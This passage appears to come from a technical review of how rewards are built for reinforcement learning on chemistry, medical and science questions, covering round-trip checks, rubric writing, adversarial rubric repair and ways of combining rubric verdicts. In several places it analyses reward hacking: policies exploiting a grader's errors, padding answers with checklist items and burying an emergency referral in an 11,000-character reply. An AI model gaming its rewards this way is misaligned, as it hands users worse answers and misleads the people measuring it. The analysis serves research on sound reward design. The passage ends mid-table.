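The evaluation of the round-trip gains is also circular, because the same frozen copy of the Molecular Transformer supplied the training reward and later measured round-trip accuracy. If the policy had learned to exploit the Transformer's mistakes, both the reward and the reported accuracy would have risen. The comparison with 14 other systems, the best of which was R-SMILES at 81.6%, is uneven because the paper's model had trained on this forward model's predictions. A second check using a forward model with different training data would have been useful, and Lan and colleagues propose independent predictors for future work.

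For each of 131 targets, organic chemists ranked three anonymous sets of ingredients by how feasible the synthesis looked: the recorded set, the new model's proposal and one from a rival, EditRetro. They ranked the new model's proposal above the recorded set for 94 targets, below it for 36 and level with it for one.

The single tie is hard to explain. The researchers say they picked the targets at random, and the model's first answer matches the record 57.9% of the time. About 76 of the 131 proposals should therefore have matched the record and tied with it. Perhaps the sample left out most of the matching answers, or the chemists ranked identical sets differently. In the first case, the result supports the view that many unrecorded proposals are reasonable, but it doesn't describe the model's answers as a whole. The chemists' preference also rests on how the reactions look on paper, whereas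 the recorded reactions come from patents that report chemists' work.

Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis*, note that no exhaustive data show how many predictions that pass or fail the round-trip accuracy test are chemically plausible. Their own system, RetroTrim, requires approval from two trained models and at least one similar reaction in a database. Chemists who reviewed its routes for 32 new drug-like targets found no nonsensical reactions. This result is encouraging for a small set, but if RetroTrim were used as a training reward, the database requirement would reject valid reactions of a kind that nobody has reported, which is part of the problem with using a single reference.

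### References checked by chemists

Expert review can remove wrong references, but it doesn't add missing ones. *SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from 350 molecules from industrial work at the company XtalPi, with reference routes that experts had validated. A prediction counts as a match only if it has the same main ingredients as the reference.

Chemists also checked each system's first answer for two kinds of fault: a competing reaction elsewhere in the molecule and an implausible mechanism. The last column estimates the share of answers that don't match the reference but have no obvious chemical fault. It is 100% minus the other two columns, and it is a minimum because any answer that both matches and has a fault is subtracted twice.

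| System | First answer matches | First answer has a fault | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGAN, a specialised model | 30.9% | 14.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.9% | 27.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% |
| SureRoute | 74.3% | 4.6% | 21.1% |

For roughly half the targets, the first three systems either gave an answer that did not match the reference but had neither fault, or gave no usable answer. Some of these answers surely fail for other reasons, such as low yield. Even so, a reward based on these carefully checked references would probably reject a large share of workable answers.

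One target molecule contains a carboxylic acid next to an ether. Most systems proposed forming the ether last, from an ingredient with a free acid. Under the basic conditions this reaction needs, the acid would react first and give the wrong product. Claude Opus 4.8 instead proposed making the acid last, by oxidising an aldehyde. Zhou and colleagues describe this route as executable, but it counts as a miss because the reference route makes the acid from an ester. Under exact matching, GRPO would give the oxidation the same negative advantage as the faulty ether formation.

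A forward model may not do better on the faulty proposal. Forward models are usually trained on reactions that worked, so their training data contains few examples in which the wrong part of a molecule reacted. SureRoute uses a rule-based program, ChemHarness, to check for such competing reactions and rank suspect answers lower.

When Zhou and colleagues used ChemHarness to reorder the answers of ten other systems, the share of first answers with a detectable fault fell below 1% for nine of them. But they counted only faults that ChemHarness could detect, so the drop follows largely from the method. The forward-model experiment has the same circularity. SureRoute's high match rate also needs some caution, because the system ranks a literature reaction first when it finds one for the exact target. The researchers say they excluded such matches "when needed", but they don't report the main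 result both with and without them.

### Reaction mechanisms with extra steps

A reaction mechanism describes a reaction one intermediate at a time. Two chemists can agree on the mechanism but write different numbers of steps because one skips an obvious proton transfer. A checker that requires the whole sequence to match the reference will then reject at least one of their answers.

Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, ran into this problem after training a model to imitate 3,650 worked mechanisms. The model got 59% of the important intermediates right but matched fewer complete mechanisms than before the training. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's tendency to write extra steps, but that is probably only part of the explanation. If a mechanism had four important intermediates and the model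 had an independent 59% chance of getting each one right, it would get all four right only about 12% of the time, even without extra steps.

Their test, FukuyamaBench, reduces the problem by comparing only checkpoints. An intermediate is a checkpoint if a bond between two atoms other than hydrogen has formed or broken, or if the molecule has changed to another class of compound. Consecutive proton transfers count as one step unless the conditions switch between acidic and basic. These rules remove many arbitrary differences, but a valid mechanism that goes through other intermediates still fails. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may give too little credit to plausible alternatives.

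The reward used for reinforcement learning is softer. Each predicted intermediate scores 1 if it matches the reference at that step, 0.1 if it is a valid molecule but doesn't match, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores over the reference's steps, with separate penalties for broken formatting.

As written, the formula compares intermediates by position. Suppose the reference is X, Y, Z, and a response gives X, a correct extra intermediate, Y and then Z. Only X matches, because the extra step shifts Y and Z by one position, so the response earns (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4. A response that gives X followed by two irrelevant molecules earns the same. The reward therefore trains the policy to match the reference's level of detail as well as its chemistry.

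A checker could instead look for X, Y and Z in the right order and ignore anything between them. This would accept the extra intermediate, but a policy could then list many possible intermediates to raise its chance of including the right ones. To prevent that, the checker would need to test whether each extra step is chemically possible.

After reinforcement learning, the model matched 8.3% of complete mechanisms in the easiest part of FukuyamaBench, compared with 6.9% for the original model. It did slightly worse on the two harder parts. With eight attempts at each easy problem, the gap widened to 15.4% against 9.0%. The model clearly learned something from the reward, but because the gain on first attempts was small, it is unclear how much of that was chemistry and how much was the expected way of dividing a mechanism into steps.

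### A treatment with more than one defensible dose

In medicine, whether an alternative is acceptable can depend on the rest of the answer. In the bicarbonate question from Gunjal and colleagues, described earlier, a checker that accepts only the reference dose of about 150 mEq would fail a well-reasoned response that recommends starting with 100 mEq, explains the danger of correcting the acidosis too quickly, and asks for a blood test before any further dose.

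Accepting any dose from 100 to 200 mEq would let this response pass, but it would also pass a response that recommends 200 mEq without planning a blood test or mentioning the danger. The lower starting dose is defensible partly because the doctor will measure its effect and adjust the treatment. A longer list of accepted doses can't include that condition, and no forward model can reliably predict how this patient would respond. The grader therefore has to read the reasons and the monitoring plan along with the dose.

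## How rubrics for scientific questions are written

A rubric can have separate criteria for the dose, the reasons and the monitoring plan, so the quality of the reward depends on whoever writes the criteria. A response earns nothing for a good point that the rubric omits, and it can earn credit for nonsense that the rubric includes, as with the "immulcifiers".

### Criteria from physicians

The best-known expert rubrics belong to HealthBench, a medical test that Arora and colleagues published in 2025. As Gunjal and colleagues describe it, HealthBench pairs 5,000 clinical conversations with about 48,000 criteria from clinicians, or roughly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points. A judge model checks responses against the criteria, and the results can be broken down by accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context and instruction following.

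These criteria can be long, averaging 41 words in the conversations that *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses for training. Criteria of this length can specify exactly what a response must contain, but they take physicians a lot of time to write.

For 4,203 of the conversations, clinicians also approved an ideal answer. Gunjal and colleagues used these answers to test whether a rubric helps a judge model recognise the better of two responses. They had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version of each ideal answer, for example by removing a safety warning or adding outdated advice. People then checked that the new versions were worse, which left 3,027 pairs. Judge models of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smaller ones improved most.

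Rubrics helped more when the language model writing them had seen a reference answer. The test's design partly explains this, because if the reference was the approved answer, its rubric would list the points that o3 had removed. The test also provides little evidence about whether a judge model would agree with physicians about two honest answers of similar quality.

### Criteria from a model and a reference answer

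To write rubrics for about 40,000 questions, Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model each question with its reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. Each criterion has a short title, one sentence saying what to look for, and one of four labels with a matching weight:

- **Essential** (5): a fact or safety check without which the response is invalid
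- **Important** (3 or 4): reasoning or detail that strongly affects quality
- **Optional** (1 or 2): a helpful extra
- **Pitfall** (−1 or −2): a common mistake or omission

The researchers wanted rubrics that draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality, put facts above style, and let a judge check each criterion without outside information. The instructions also state that the reference answer may not be exhaustive. The models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question, close to the minimum.

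A short reference gives the rubric writer little to work from. The reference for the boric acid question is one sentence that only names the better solvent. Only one of the seven criteria, worth 5 of the 24 positive points, follows from it. The other six, including the one on immulcifiers, came from the question and o3-mini's own knowledge.

The bicarbonate rubric had a much fuller reference, but its criteria overlap. It gives 5 points for the formula, 3 for showing the arithmetic, and 3 for using the patient's weight and blood values, which the question already supplies. A response that worked through the formula but recommended the dangerous full dose could earn about half of the 22 positive points if the judge read the arithmetic criterion generously.

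### An illustrative rubric

The following rubric is an invented example in the same format. The question is "Why does penicillin kill growing bacteria but leave human cells unharmed?" The reference answer is "Penicillin blocks the enzymes that cross-link peptidoglycan in the bacterial cell wall. Growing bacteria then burst. Human cells have no peptidoglycan."

| Label | Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
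| Essential | 5 | States that penicillin blocks the enzymes that cross-link peptidoglycan, the mesh that strengthens a bacterial cell wall |
| Essential | 5 | States that human cells have no peptidoglycan |
| Important | 4 | Explains that a weakened wall cannot withstand the pressure inside the cell |
| Important | 3 | Explains that growing bacteria are vulnerable because they are building new wall |
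| Optional | 2 | Mentions that bacteria without a cell wall, such as *Mycoplasma*, resist penicillin |
| Optional | 1 | Names the enzymes as penicillin-binding proteins |
| Pitfall | −1 | Says that penicillin works by blocking bacterial ribosomes, as some other antibiotics do |

The fourth and fifth criteria go beyond the reference, so someone has to check them separately. A first draft might also have contained the faulty criteria in the next table.

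| Faulty draft | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vague: "Explains the mechanism clearly" | A fluent account of ribosomes could pass | Name the mechanism, as the first criterion does |
| Compound: "States that penicillin blocks cross-linking and that human cells have no peptidoglycan" | The judge has no correct verdict for a response that contains only one of the two facts | Split it into the two Essential criteria |
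| Restates the reference: "Says that growing bacteria then burst" | A response can repeat the phrase without giving a cause, and a strict judge may reject "the cells rupture" | Ask for the cause, as the third criterion does |

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a similar pair of examples to the models that write their medical rubrics. The bad criterion is "The response is comprehensive", and the good one is that the response explains that the body converts tryptophan to serotonin and then to melatonin. In a later step, a model looks for compound criteria and for ones that an empty response would meet, such as "The response does not mention antibiotics". This step keeps a criterion that requires the response to say that a drug is unsafe for a certain patient, because the response must state a medical fact to meet it.

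### Longer lists and agreement between models

Rubrics can also be longer. Chen and colleagues asked o3 to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of their 545,000 open-ended science questions, after analysing the question and attempting a solution if necessary. The average rubric has 14.5 criteria, of which 4.3 are Essential. The total is almost eight million criteria, too many for any team of experts to write or even read.

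Most of this detail must come from o3, because the reference answers are too short to contain it. They average 30 tokens across the whole collection of verifiable and open-ended questions. Even if the answers to verifiable questions had zero length, the answers to open-ended questions would average only about 56 tokens, or fewer than four per criterion. o3's mistakes therefore become part of the reward.

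RubricHub, another large collection, starts with coarse criteria and breaks them into finer ones. According to Zhu and colleagues, it also pools criteria from several models. Pooling makes it less likely that a rubric omits something important, but a false criterion from any model can enter the pool.

Zhu and colleagues instead keep only what several models agree on. Their procedure has five steps:

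1. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria, including some that the reference answer does not meet.
2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviews the criteria and rejects questions where they contain serious medical errors or conflict with the reference.
3. It groups criteria that ask for the same thing in different words.
4. A program keeps a group only if all three models contributed to it.
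5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro turns each surviving group into one criterion, starting from the longest version, or drops it.

At most ten criteria remain, and the researchers add two general ones, on factual correctness and appropriateness. The table compares the finished collection with the others.

| Collection | Writer | Questions | Criteria per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | 5,000 | about 10 |
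| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o, with the reference | 20,166 | 7.5 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, science | o3-mini, with the reference | 20,625 | 7.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | o3 | 545,000 | 14.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three models in agreement | 5,166 | 9.5, plus 2 general ones |

Two medical experts rated criteria for 17 questions without knowing the source of each criterion. Both judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the criteria from single models. Nearly all criteria from both sources were medically valid. However, both experts found compound criteria slightly more often in the consensus rubrics. The difference could be due to chance, but starting from the longest version of each criterion may well have contributed.

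About a fifth of the consensus criteria failed at least one of the four tests: that a criterion be valid, be relevant, not overlap with others, and make only one demand. The experts agreed on whether a criterion passed all four in 81% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Even specialists often disagree about what makes a good criterion. The experts rated only the criteria on the list, so the study didn't test whether any were missing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity can exclude a useful criterion that only one or two models generated.

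To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on the same questions with criteria from each source. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The third column shows the average score on the paper's other five medical tests, which have fixed answers.

| Source of criteria | HealthBench-Hard | Other medical tests | IFEval |
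|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.3 | 53.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 | 53.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.6 | 54.0 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 52.2 | 80.6 |
| Consensus | 32.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 |

Consensus criteria clearly improved the HealthBench-Hard score, which a judge model assigns using a rubric. They did not improve the average score on questions with fixed answers. The model also became much worse at following instructions, though later changes to the scoring and training brought its IFEval score back to 74.7. It had evidently learned to write answers that cover more of what physicians ask for, but there is no sign in these tests that it knew more medicine. Each result comes from one training run.

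### Experts and models compared

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HealthBench questions with rubrics from different sources and tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations. It scored 34.8% after training on physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics produced without them.

The first two scores are effectively equal. Reference-based rubrics scored 35.9% in one of the paper's comparisons and 37.2% in another, apparently with the same setup, so a one-point gap means little. Still, it is surprising that the physicians' rubrics had no advantage even though the test used criteria from the same project. One possible reason is that the model-written rubrics also drew on expert work, since they were based on answers that clinicians had approved. Using physicians' knowledge through approved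 answers may take less work than using it through lists of criteria.

When models wrote rubrics without a reference, the choice of model made only a modest difference. Rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and those from Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters led to 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%. The researchers conclude that more capable models generally write better rubrics, but the Qwen results are too close together to support this.

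The same experiments tested the effect of removing parts of the rubric. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, removing the Pitfall criteria didn't change it, and removing the labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write weak pitfalls because writing them requires anticipating which mistakes a policy will make, which often takes human experience. A reference answer shows what a good response contains, so it doesn't help much in predicting those mistakes.

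RubricBench, a 2026 benchmark, compares model-written rubrics with expert ones more directly, and Zhu and colleagues report that it found a substantial gap between them. This gap may be compatible with the training results, because a rubric can lack several of an expert's criteria and still rank the answers in a group in nearly the same order. GRPO would then make similar updates. The missing criteria would matter most when every answer in the group makes the same serious mistake, because no other criterion would reveal it.

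### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for missing criteria by trying to cheat the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with several copies of one language model in different roles. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but still fail the task. If a judge model gives it full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now scores lower and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without a change.

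In one of the paper's examples, a rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a criterion about the continent. In the other example, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. The repaired criterion includes the correct definition.

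The second repair should work for any response to the question, but the first blocks only one of an unlimited number of false statements. In the penicillin example, a response could meet all six positive criteria and also claim that penicillin cures influenza. A new criterion about influenza would not penalize the same claim about measles. A general criterion on factual correctness, like the one Zhu and colleagues add to every rubric, covers both claims, but the judge model must then identify false statements without help from the rubric.

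Yang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in all the roles, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote directly from the question and 74.0% for the best rival method. The figure fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults and did not write a response, so most of the gain depended on having an actual bad answer to examine. On JudgeBench, one of the sources of these pairs, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the repairs evidently sharpened existing criteria more than they added new ones.

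The choice of model mattered more than repair. On JudgeBench, repair raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%, but GLM-5.1's rubrics reached 85.4% without repair and 86.3% with it. JudgeBench questions have objectively correct answers, and a self-contained rubric has to include them. A model that can solve the question therefore has a large advantage in writing the rubric.

Next, the researchers trained three small models on 2,000 everyday chat requests. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The models also improved on HealthBench-Hard, although they had not trained on medical rubrics. The seven-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 29.6 after training on unrepaired rubrics. The evidence for repair is weaker on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, which matters most for scientific questions, because other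 rubrics did better there for two of the three models.

Like the filters for wrong references, the attacks miss any false statement that the model treats as true, because the same model plays every role. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the repaired rubric.

### Revising a rubric during training

Online Rubrics Elicitation, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares the policy's responses with reference responses in pairs during training and derives new criteria from the differences. Yang and colleagues object that such methods can only react to behaviour the policy has already shown. But the new criteria address mistakes the policy actually makes, which the writer of a pitfall criterion has to guess in advance.

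Fan and Yoon revise the wording of existing criteria. In their example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. A response can meet the criterion "considers the patient's location" by remarking that guidelines vary between regions. The revised criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives.

After each stage of training, a model proposes a revision to the criteria based on the policy's recent responses. The revision has to bring the judge's verdicts on held-out responses closer to those of a reference panel. A separate review also has to confirm that the requirement itself hasn't changed, because otherwise the criteria could gradually come to describe whatever the policy already does.

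By the end of training, this process had revised 45% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria and 30% of the 2,949 criteria for PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts. These figures include changes to a label that links each criterion to an altered version of the question, so not every revision changed the wording. The HealthBench criteria, which physicians had written, still grew from an average of 41 words to 46, so even long criteria written by experts seem to leave room for a judge model to misread them.

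With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the full method reached 13.0% on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.8% before training and 10.6% after ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. The method also adjusts the weights, checks the response for evidence supporting each credit and adds a reward for answering factual questions, so the gain doesn't come from the revisions alone. When the researchers froze both the wording and the weights, the score fell by 3.2 points.

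Fan and Yoon then trained a new model from the start on the final rubric, without revising it further. The model reached only 9.0%, below the result of ordinary training. They suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each version of the rubric fits the mistakes the policy is making at that stage. That is plausible, since a criterion that separates two nearly good answers may produce the same score for every answer from an untrained policy. But each figure comes from a single training run, and differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

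## Turning rubric verdicts into a reward

A rubric gives several verdicts on a response, but GRPO needs one reward. The method of combining the verdicts can determine which of two responses the update makes more likely.

### Two ways to combine the verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues compare two methods. In explicit aggregation, the judge model checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results:

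r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. For training, they gave each label a fixed weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. A pitfall counts as met when the response avoids the mistake.

In implicit aggregation, the judge model receives the response and the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge model, rather than a formula, determines how much a missed criterion lowers the rating.

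The table applies the explicit formula to the penicillin rubric from the previous section. Response A describes the effect on bacteria in detail but never explains why human cells are safe. Response B states only the two Essential facts.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin blocks the cross-linking enzymes | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Human cells have no peptidoglycan | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
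| A weakened wall cannot withstand the pressure | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Growing bacteria are building new wall | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| *Mycoplasma* resists penicillin | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Names penicillin-binding proteins | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids the mistake about ribosomes | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Explicit reward** | | 3.9 / 4.9 = 0.80 | 2.9 / 4.9 = 0.59 |

Response A gets a higher reward than Response B even though it leaves half the question unanswered. In a GRPO group of only these two responses, A would get an advantage of +1 and B −1.

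With implicit aggregation, a judge model might rate A at 6 and B at 7 because A misses an Essential point, which would reverse the advantages. It might instead rate A higher for its detail. Unlike the explicit reward, the implicit rating can't be recomputed from the verdicts.

The denominator in the explicit formula makes rewards comparable between questions with different rubrics. It has almost no effect in GRPO, because all answers to a question share the same denominator and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The relative sizes of the weights still matter. Explicit aggregation also takes more compute than implicit aggregation if each criterion needs its own call to the judge model. For 16 responses and 7.5 criteria, it needs 120 calls per question, while implicit aggregation needs 16.

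### What training on these rewards achieved

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on their medical and science questions, about 20,000 of each, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubrics with two simpler rewards, both ratings from 1 to 10. The judge gets only the question and the response for Direct-Likert, and also gets the reference answer for Reference-Likert.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. It scored up to 31% higher than Direct-Likert on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so if the Direct-Likert policy answered 35% of GPQA-Diamond correctly, a 7% gain would be about 2.5 percentage points, or five questions. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as correctness and conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

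The previous section compared three sources of rubrics on HealthBench. The same experiment, which used about 3,500 conversations for training, also included methods without rubrics:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct-Likert | 23.9% |
| Reference-Likert | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
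| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

The weakest rubric method, whose rubrics were written without reference answers, did about as well as Reference-Likert. The researchers say it did significantly better, but the difference is 0.3 points, and apparently identical training with rubrics from o3-mini scored 32.0% in one of their tables and 32.4% in another. Rubrics written with access to the reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for Reference-Likert, which also used those answers. Turning the reference into criteria therefore seems to have added about four points.

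GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that exploited the grader's mistakes would have raised its test score along with its reward. GPQA-Diamond avoids most of this problem because a program extracts the chosen option, and another model does so only when the program cannot find one.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge model used in training. Policies trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, and those trained with direct ratings scored between 22.0% and 25.4%. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge, Qwen-7B, raising the score from 22.0% to 26.7%. They conclude that rubrics make results more consistent across judge models, but the two ranges are almost equally wide. The smallest judge with a rubric also produced a better policy than judges two and four times its size, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

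### How easy criteria make up for a decisive one

Response A earned its high reward through compensation, meeting several easier criteria to make up for missing a decisive one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how compensation affects a policy during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with explicit aggregation and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set contains criteria for individual conversations, which resemble the training rubrics. The second contains criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a response clearly states an emergency referral, and played no part in training. The researchers call the score on the first set coverage and the score on the second appropriateness.

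Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the last two effects are hardly distinguishable from noise. If these effects are additive, an answer could gain about six points by dropping its key recommendation and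 naming one more checklist item.

Two obvious remedies failed. Limiting response length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving duplicate and formatting criteria no weight left appropriateness at 25.3.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

The paper proposes conjunctive grouping, which divides the rubric into two to five groups and credits a group only if the response meets every criterion in it:

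R = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ,

where Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and sₖ is 1 if the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise. For a medical emergency, the groups might cover dangerous causes, tests and where the patient should go.

Suppose a rubric has one group of three equally weighted criteria, and the policy independently meets two easy ones 90% of the time each and a hard one 20% of the time. Under explicit aggregation, meeting any one criterion ten percentage points more often raises the average reward by 0.033. With grouping, the same improvement adds 0.018 for an easy criterion (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2) but 0.081 for the hard one (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). Grouping therefore gives the policy a larger reward for improving on the criterion it usually misses.

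Grouping can also be unfair to a short, correct answer. In the penicillin example, one group might contain the criteria on how bacteria die, and another might contain the two on human cells and *Mycoplasma*. Response A would earn 3.6 / 4.9, or 0.73, from the group on bacteria alone. Response B would earn nothing, because it omits at least one detail from each group. Grouping makes the Optional criteria compulsory, and it still lets a complete group compensate for a failed one.

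The paper's full method, ProRubric, has a model rewrite each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for the whole group. The table compares the rewards on the medical questions, and each result from a trained model is an average over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
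|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Explicit aggregation | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that explicit aggregation caused part of the loss. Implicit aggregation without grouping did as well as ProRubric, so the more elaborate method has little advantage here.

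All the trained policies remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to compensation between groups, but the single-group version scored no higher, even though it has no other group to compensate for a failure. Perhaps the rubrics encourage extra material under any method of combining the verdicts. The comparison also favors the untrained model, because it gives short, cautious answers that leave out much of what the other criteria require.

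On science questions, the researchers measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. None of the four covers scientific correctness. Explicit aggregation lowered the score by 11.2 points, while ProRubric lowered it by 3.7. Implicit aggregation and grouping with the original wording did little better than explicit aggregation. Most of the loss came from repetition and unnecessary material.

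Two judge models disagreed about whether these longer science answers were better. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them to the untrained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons. GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 15 and preferred the untrained model's answers in 151.

### A separate term for the final answer

Chen and colleagues keep the weighted sum but add a term for the final answer:

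R = (4a + Σ wᵢcᵢ) / (4 + Σ wᵢ),

where a is 1 if the judge model finds that the boxed final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The criteria have the same weights as in Gunjal and colleagues' explicit formula. Chen and colleagues state that this separation ensures that meeting part of the rubric "cannot compensate for an incorrect final answer".

The formula doesn't ensure this. One of their rubrics asks about the inherited features of archosaurs, the group that includes crocodiles and birds. It has four Essential, four Important, two Optional and four Pitfall criteria, with a total weight of 11. If avoided pitfalls count as met, a response that gets only the final answer wrong earns 11 / 15, or 0.73. A response that gets the final answer right and avoids the pitfalls but meets only two Essential criteria earns 9.6 / 15, or 0.64.

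Meeting other criteria can make up for a wrong final answer unless the final answer outweighs all the criteria combined. The average rubric here has 14.5 criteria, 4.3 of them Essential, so its total weight would be about 7.4 even if the rest were all Optional. Chen and colleagues also mention an optional gate that generally keeps the reward at or below 0.5 unless the final answer is right. A strict gate would prevent a wrong final answer from outscoring a right one, but they don't say whether their reported runs used the gate.

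The paper compares rewards by training with each one from the same starting policy. GPQA-General is its version of GPQA-Diamond without answer options, and a judge model compares the answers with references.

| Reward | Training questions | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Final-answer verdict alone | 100,000 open-ended | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Explicit aggregation alone | 100,000 open-ended | 48.7 | 18.7 |
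| Criteria plus final answer | 100,000 open-ended | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Rule-based checker | 100,000 verifiable | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Checker, and criteria plus final answer | 100,000 verifiable and 53,000 open-ended | 54.2 | 24.9 |

The combined reward beat both of its parts, even though its most heavily weighted term made the policy worse when used alone. A plausible explanation is that a policy that games the final-answer verdict with an empty or meaningless answer would lose the points for the criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, however, training on verifiable questions with a rule-based checker still worked better than training on open-ended questions with any reward. Adding open-ended questions to the verifiable ones raised the score further, but that run also used about 50% more questions.

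The GPQA-General results need more caution because the evaluation uses the same grading instructions as the final-answer term in training. The paper also gives two scores for what appears to be the same starting policy, 16.3 in this comparison and 24.6 in another. If the higher figure is right, training on criteria plus the final answer did not improve the score on this test.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker result of explicit aggregation partly to a narrow spread of rewards, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 compared with 0.24 for the combined reward. Because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, a narrow spread should do harm only when grading errors are large compared with the real differences between answers. Their other, more direct explanation is that longer responses collected more points, which encouraged length. After 100 training steps, responses under explicit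 aggregation averaged more than 8,192 tokens, compared with about 6,300 under the rule-based checker.

The final four-billion-parameter model scored 63.2 on GPQA-Diamond, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 60.0. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, when imitating responses from stronger models raised the score from 36.7 to 59.2. The last four points came from reinforcement learning on both kinds of question, so they can't be credited to rubrics alone.

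### The policy as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) have the policy grade its own responses. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations with physicians' rubrics. At each step, the current policy wrote four responses per conversation, checked each response against every criterion separately and added up the points. The table shows scores on HealthBench-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1.

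| Model | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 14.7% |
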